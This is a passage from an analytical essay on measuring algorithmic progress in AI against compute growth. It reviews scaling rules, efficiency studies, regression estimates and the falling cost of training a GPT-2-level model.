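Chinchilla's main advantage over Gopher was a better rule for choosing how large to make a model and how long to train it. It needed no new kind of chip and almost no change to the network. The new rule is an algorithmic innovation by the definition used here, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) counts the switch from OpenAI's rule to DeepMind's as a multiplier on compute.

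Chinchilla was also an exception to the claim that the most dramatic systems use the most compute. Judging by parameter and token counts, Megatron-Turing NLG used almost 50% more compute than Chinchilla. Yet Chinchilla, with less than a seventh as many parameters, beat it on LAMBADA and on three of the four common-sense tests for which both have scores, mostly by small margins.

Chinchilla's division of the budget is best only if training is the main expense. A company that expects many users can save money by training a smaller model for longer than the rule recommends, as Meta did with its LLaMA models in 2023. Neither law takes into account how much a model will be used.

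DeepMind found its rule through fairly small experiments, the largest of its nine fixed compute budgets being about half of one per cent of Gopher's. But the 2020 law also came from small experiments, and part of its error came from models that were too small to show the trend correctly. A laboratory with more compute could run larger tests, which gave it a better chance of learning how to use the rest of its compute.

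## How much progress came from compute and how much from algorithms

Chinchilla beat Gopher with the same compute budget, so more compute can't explain its lead. In most comparisons, the effects of compute and algorithms are harder to separate, because a newer model usually has both a better method and a larger compute budget. Since 2020, several research groups have tried to estimate how much each contributed. Their estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from less than twofold to about sixfold a year.

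### A common unit

To compare a better method with a larger budget, researchers express both as amounts of compute. If an old method needs compute C_old to reach some level of performance and a new one needs C_new, then

compute-equivalent gain = C_old / C_new

A method that needs 20 petaflop/s-days where its predecessor needed 100 has a gain of 5. A model's effective compute is the amount that a chosen reference method would have needed to do as well:

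effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency relative to the reference

A laboratory with ten times as many operations and a method five times as efficient therefore has 50 times the effective compute. Because the two factors multiply, researchers divide the credit by logarithms, which add. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarises earlier estimates for roughly a decade of language models as four orders of magnitude from algorithms and seven from physical compute:

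10^4 × 10^7 = 10^11, so 4 + 7 = 11

Counting each tenfold increase in effective compute equally gives algorithms 4/11 of the credit, or 36 per cent, and compute 64 per cent. This convention is sensible for language models because, under a power law, each tenfold increase reduces the avoidable error by the same percentage. But the 36 per cent is easy to misread, because without the better algorithms the same chips would have had one ten-thousandth of the effective compute, a much greater loss than the figure suggests. The convention also assumes that a better method multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale.

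### AlexNet for a forty-fourth of the compute

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, a study from OpenAI, compared 16 image-labelling networks, mostly by retraining public versions of them on ImageNet. For each one, they calculated the compute it took to match their copy of AlexNet, whose five best guesses included the right label 79.1 per cent of the time. These are four of the networks that set efficiency records:

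| Network | Reduction in passes through the photographs | Reduction in arithmetic per pass | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11-fold | 0.38 (an increase) | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 8.2-fold | 1.35-fold | 11 |
| ShuffleNet, second version | 4.5-fold | 5.5-fold | 25 |
| EfficientNet | 22-fold | 2.0-fold | 44 |

EfficientNet, a Google network from 2019, matched the accuracy of AlexNet, from 2012, with 44 times less computation. It needed 4 passes through the training photographs instead of 90, and half as much arithmetic for each photograph. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would have made the same training 11 times cheaper.

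(The study's appendix gives the totals in teraflop/s-days, but its numbers work only if the unit is 10^15 operations. The ratios are unaffected.)

The result depends somewhat on choices the researchers had to make. AlexNet reached 78.8 per cent accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also reduced the size of the training steps more smoothly than the public versions did, which often improved the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

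A more basic limit is that the study measures only how much less compute is needed to reach an old result. AlexNet is the starting point, so it counts as no progress, although no earlier system could do what it did. Measuring the contribution of AlexNet's own ideas would require knowing how much compute a 2011 method would have needed to match it, which was not feasible to test. Hernandez and Brown give the example of DQN, the program that learned Atari games. Enlarging it until it played Go as well as AlphaGo might have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used, or more. They thought that new abilities probably accounted for more of algorithmic progress than the reductions in compute they could observe.

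They nevertheless combined their figure with OpenAI's 2018 chart. Training compute had grown 300,000-fold, and by 2018 efficiency on ImageNet had improved 25-fold, which gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about 80 per cent of that increase. This estimate covers the years before OpenAI's March 2019 announcement more directly than the others do, and it supports the emphasis on compute. But it probably understates the contribution of algorithms, because it leaves out new abilities and counts as compute all the growth that researchers achieved by finding ways to train on more chips at once.

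Progress on ImageNet may also have been slower than elsewhere. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute. That estimate is less reliable because they put the older system at 4.0 × 10^19 operations, five times OpenAI's 2018 figure for one such network, presumably because the original result combined five networks. For a single network, the gain would be about 12-fold. They also listed OpenAI Five's Rerun as a fivefold gain, but acknowledged that the first run used some of its compute to adapt to changes in the game.

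### A trend fitted to 231 language models

Retraining every important language model would cost far too much. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, mostly used published results instead. They collected the scores of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard sources of test text, Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank. They then took DeepMind's formula for a model's loss and let each parameter and each token become more valuable with time:

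L = A / (N e^(at))^α + B / (D e^(bt))^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and t is time in years. a and b are the rates at which methods improve, and α and β describe how much the loss falls as models and training sets grow. The researchers left out the constant for the unpredictability of text because their data were too noisy to estimate it.

The best fit implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, that amounts to a 22,000-fold gain. Physical compute grew about a million-fold in the same period, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold, with 58 per cent of the increase from compute in logarithms. (The seven orders of magnitude in the example above are one more than Ho and colleagues' own figure for compute.)

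Ho and colleagues also divided the credit with Shapley values, a method from game theory. It adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, notes how much each one improves the predicted result, and averages the improvements. In this table, an LSTM is a recurrent network with a memory that holds information over longer passages:

| From | To | Larger models and more text (%) | Better methods (%) |
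|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 59 | 41 |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-2, 2019 | 75 | 25 |
| LSTM, 2016 | GPT-2, 2019 | 87 | 13 |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-2, 2019 | 95 | 5 |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 81 | 19 |

These figures are weak evidence that GPT-2's gains came mainly from scale. The formula assumes that methods improve at a steady rate, so the 5 per cent in the fourth row mainly reflects how little time passed between the two models and reveals almost nothing about what OpenAI did differently. The researchers warn against using their model for short periods or particular innovations. "Better methods" also includes better training text, because the two can't be separated in the data, so OpenAI's careful selection of web pages for GPT-2 would count as a method.

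In a separate fit, switching to a transformer was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute, with a plausible range of 3.3 to 46. A 7.2-fold gain is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

The 22,000-fold figure comes from extending the trend over nine years, and Ho and colleagues were cautious about it. No pair of models in the collection shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Some methods stop helping as models grow, and others do little until a model is large.

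*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) identifies a different problem with the formula, which treats all laboratories in a given year as if their algorithms were equally good. Some are better, and laboratories choose their budgets with some knowledge of how good their methods are. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most text, the fit attributes some of the methods' gains to text and underestimates algorithmic progress. If laboratories with weaker methods compensate by using more text, it overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45 per cent a year was estimated at 16.5 per cent when the correlation between the quality of methods and the amount of text was 0.5, and at 93 per cent when it was −0.5.

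Some evidence suggests that the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too high. Experiments that change only the amount of text put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Calculating the rate involves dividing by β, so the estimate could be nine times too high. Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument, and the full correction is hard to believe because it would turn a 22,000-fold gain into a threefold one, less than the transformer alone seems to have contributed. Still, the underlying problem affects almost any estimate from published models. To address it, Whitfill suggests running experiments in which researchers assign the compute or the method at random, or looking for cases in which something unrelated to the quality of a laboratory's algorithms changed how much compute it used.

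### When better methods pay more at larger scale

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran controlled experiments called ablations for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, released in November 2025 and later revised. They started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler one, and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss.

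Most components had little effect on efficiency. A newer activation function, the step that keeps two successive matrix multiplications from collapsing into one, raised efficiency by a factor of 1.17, and a better way to represent word order raised it by 1.44. Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main calculation instead of after it raised efficiency by a factor of 1.87, and a better rule for adjusting the parameters raised it by 1.67. Switching between common schedules for shrinking the training steps changed efficiency by less than 5 per cent.

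The combined effect of the changes was also smaller than the product of their separate effects. Multiplying the separate results for four of the changes gave a predicted 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but when the researchers undid all four together, they measured a 1.33-fold loss. For the whole path from an LSTM to the modern transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which would run worse than a Model T because its other parts were not designed for that engine. The test would therefore exaggerate how much of the car's progress came from engines.

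Some innovations were too hard to test at this size. Estimates from other studies put the gains at about twofold for mixture-of-experts networks (in which only some parts of the network process each token), threefold for better text and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the gains from the tested innovations gives a total of about 76-fold, roughly 290 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold.

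Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to about 20 million and 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each:

transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

C is training compute in operations, and 1.9 is the loss that no model can remove. The transformer's error falls more steeply, so its advantage widens as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows that the compute-equivalent gain rises as C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so each tenfold increase in that compute nearly doubles the gain. The measured gain was 7.9-fold when the avoidable loss was 3.4 and 29-fold when it was 2.5. But a transformer without the post-2017 changes had almost the same slope as the modern one, 0.089 compared with 0.093.

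DeepMind's rule for dividing compute between parameters and text also becomes more valuable with scale. According to the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derived, replacing OpenAI's 2020 rule with DeepMind's brings almost no gain at 10^19 operations, a 1.8-fold gain at 10^21 and a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10^22, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. They extended the curves to that budget and reconstructed the total:

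| Change | Gain at the 2023 budget | Share of the total in logarithms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with OpenAI's 2020 rule | 352-fold | 72 |
| OpenAI's rule to DeepMind's | 3.7-fold | 16 |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12 |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100 |

The two changes whose value grows with scale account for 88 per cent. The 22,000 figure is still 6.5 times the total, and the researchers suggest that better text, better tokens and many small innovations might explain the difference.

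At 40 tokens per parameter, the setting in these experiments, the largest transformer would have needed about 2 × 10^17 operations, so the extrapolation extends the curves by a factor of more than 60,000. If the difference between the two slopes is 25 per cent larger or smaller than measured, with the curves held in place at 10^16 operations, the total could be anything from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Other ways of making the same adjustment give an even wider range. People have spent years learning how to train large transformers but not large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The fitted curves also assume that developers in each period followed the scaling rule of the day, which many probably did not.

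The widening gap is better supported than any of these totals, and it is evidence against the idea that algorithms improve at a rate independent of compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 operations, the gain over the decade might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would supply in ten years. Most of the reconstructed gain appeared because compute budgets grew, even though the transformer had been available since 2017. Whether to credit that gain to algorithms or to compute is therefore a matter of choice.

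The same models can also show either rapid algorithmic progress or none, depending on the reference method. If developers train the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer on more compute every year, its gain over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent annually, while its gain over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold.

This suggests that OpenAI's large budget was valuable in 2019 largely because the transformer already existed. The fitted curves put the transformer's advantage at about 77-fold for typical 2017 budgets, and it was growing. If the curves are roughly right, a recurrent network would have needed about a hundred times GPT-2's compute to match it. They also explain why a lab with little compute could have underestimated the transformer.

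### "Secret sauce" at the frontier and below it

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked whether leading companies owe their position to private techniques or to compute. The three MIT researchers (Neil Thompson also worked on both of the previous language-model studies) used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance by MMLU-Pro, a difficult set of exam questions, and fitted

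ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

where y is the score, after a correction for guessing, and C is training compute. The period term covers progress that all developers share, the developer term covers a company's lasting advantage, and the remainder covers whatever is peculiar to one model. Dividing a term by 0.79 converts it into powers of ten of compute. Microsoft's developer term was 1.41, for example, so its models did as well as if they had used 10^(1.41/0.79), or about 61, times as much compute as those of small developers. DeepSeek's advantage was only 2.3-fold.

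At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The best model of the first year in the data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2 per cent, and the best of the final period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6 per cent, a rise of about 2.5 on the formula's logarithmic scale. Extra compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company advantages 0.3. The part of the scores that the formula doesn't explain reduced the rise by 1.3, because Llama 2 70B scored higher than the formula predicts and GPT-4.5 scored lower.

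This breakdown depends on a doubtful estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, about 4 × 10^27 operations, which the study took from a website that estimates the size of unpublished models. That is more than four times Our World in Data's highest estimate for any model, including GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth as much, compute would contribute about 2.1 and the remainder would subtract only 0.5. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without this website's estimates and still found that compute mattered most at the frontier. Their main conclusion therefore holds, but their claim that the top models' compute grew 5,000-fold may not.

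Below the frontier, technique mattered much more. Among the main developers, the compute needed for a score of 15 per cent fell 50-fold, with company advantages and shared progress contributing about equally. Even within one company, models near the top of the efficiency range got 41 times as much out of their compute as those near the bottom. Some of this efficiency may come from larger models, because a small model can learn from text that a larger model has written, and the small model's compute figure does not include the larger model's training.

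Shared progress across the whole period was 7.5-fold, a little over threefold a year. All of this gain came between the first period and the second, which ended in mid-2024, and there was none in the third. The study excludes reasoning models, the main innovation of the final months it covers.

The data start too late to measure progress in 2019, but they can be used to check OpenAI's statement against a later generation of models. The most capable of those models did use the most compute. Better technique mattered most below the frontier, as it had with ELECTRA in 2019.

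### Many benchmarks on one scale

A single test soon becomes too easy to show progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined 38 tests and 179 models by giving each model a level of capability and each test a level of difficulty. A model scores about half marks on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute F as

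capability = k ln F + b

where b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since the models in each generation share a training recipe. This avoids part of the problem that Whitfill identified. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of

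e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 per year

This is higher than the other estimates:

| Study | Measure of performance | Algorithmic gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Prediction of text, to 2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Prediction of text, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, shared progress only | About 3-fold |
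| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 38 tests combined | 6-fold |

The sixfold figure is also the least certain, with a range from no progress to 50-fold. Using only the newest Llama generation gives 20-fold, while using either older generation gives four- or fivefold. The formula assumes that gains do not depend on scale, an assumption that Gundlach and colleagues' experiments contradict.

Some of the differences between the estimates are probably real, however. The combined tests include reasoning models and measure the effects of everything developers do after pre-training, whereas the two studies of text prediction leave those effects out. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms and data alone would have added about 0.3. By those figures, algorithms and data account for slightly more than half of recent progress, which is hard to reconcile with the 80 to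 90 per cent that Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute. The higher figure for algorithms should not be applied to 2019, when developers improved models far less after pre-training.

### The compute needed to find better algorithms

If researchers can find good methods only through large experiments, even the algorithmic share of progress depends on compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested this with 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used to pre-train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute of all the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

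Many algorithmic innovations needed very little compute. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, or less than half a petaflop/s-day, on a single machine with eight GPUs. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no compute because they calculate the same result more efficiently and so require no full training run. Some of these still needed a large machine for a short time. Microsoft's ZeRO, for example, took almost no training compute, but the researchers tested it on hardware with a top speed of 50 petaflop/s.

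About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more compute than GPT-2's training run used, or on no more than eight Nvidia H100 chips. But among innovations that took a significant number of operations, the number needed grew about 2.5-fold a year.

These figures leave out failed experiments, earlier research and later tests at full scale. That omission matters most for innovations that help most at large scale. A laboratory testing DeepMind's scaling rule at 10^19 operations would have seen no benefit, according to Gundlach and colleagues' formula. The transformer, by contrast, already had a clear advantage in small experiments, although they did not show how large that advantage would become. Barnett also counts only published methods, and large companies may keep their most expensive discoveries secret.

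This evidence suggests that a small group could still have made an important discovery in 2019, but would have needed a larger laboratory to find out how useful it was.

### The falling cost of GPT-2

In January 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, trained a model to match GPT-2 in 3.04 hours on eight H100s for about $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026). He put the original training cost at $43,000, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. The new model matches GPT-2 on CORE, an average over 22 tests, but not necessarily in everything it writes.

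The starting figure needs checking. nanochat's *Leaderboard*, a page of Karpathy's project for training small language models, bases it on 32 third-generation TPU chips running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. But Google charged $8 for a board of four chips. Either OpenAI used 32 boards, which people often call TPUs, or the run cost a quarter as much as Karpathy says. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy credits the savings to better hardware, software, algorithms and data, without giving each a number. The chips' top speeds and prices allow a rough division:

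| | If OpenAI used 128 chips | If OpenAI used 32 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in 2019 | $43,000 | $10,750 |
| Fall in cost by January 2026 | 590-fold | 150-fold |
| Due to more peak operations per dollar | 5.4-fold | 5.4-fold |
| Due to software, algorithms and text | 110-fold | 27-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, cheaper hardware explains between a quarter and a third of the fall. Software such as FlashAttention, which reorganises the attention calculation so that chips spend less time waiting for data, can only bring a chip up to its top speed. If GPT-2's TPUs ran at the 37 per cent utilisation that Google reached with T5, software contributed at most a factor of 2.7. Better algorithms and training text must then have contributed at least 40-fold in the first case and 10-fold in the second.

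By 4 March 2026, the record had fallen to 2.02 hours, or about $48 at the same hourly price. Switching to a different collection of training text had cut it from 2.76 hours to 2.02 in one step, about three quarters of the improvement since January when measured on a logarithmic scale. The usual division into compute and algorithms understates the contribution of better text.

A related contest keeps the hardware fixed, so better chips don't contribute to the gains. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the time needed to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set loss on eight H100s fell 19-fold, from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 2 minutes 20 seconds by late 2025. Progress was much faster than the long-run trend, partly because contestants could add years of existing innovations to a simple starting program.

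Further gains can take a lot of searching. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a two-week attempt by AI agents to reduce the number of training steps in a version of this contest. The agents made about 10,000 training runs, used about 14,000 hours of Nvidia H200 chip time and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a 2 per cent reduction. Such a search is worth the computing time only if the improvement also works in much larger models.

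Excluding hardware gains, the January result implies that training a model to GPT-2's level became 1.6 to 2.0 times as efficient each year. This is slower than the 2.8-fold annual gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found across models of all sizes, as one would expect if some innovations help larger models more.

The calculation also shows how much OpenAI's need for compute depended on the methods of 2019. A university could have afforded to match GPT-2 that year if the January 2026 recipe had been known and had run equally well on the V100s of the time. The training would have taken about 190 GPU-hours and cost less than $500.
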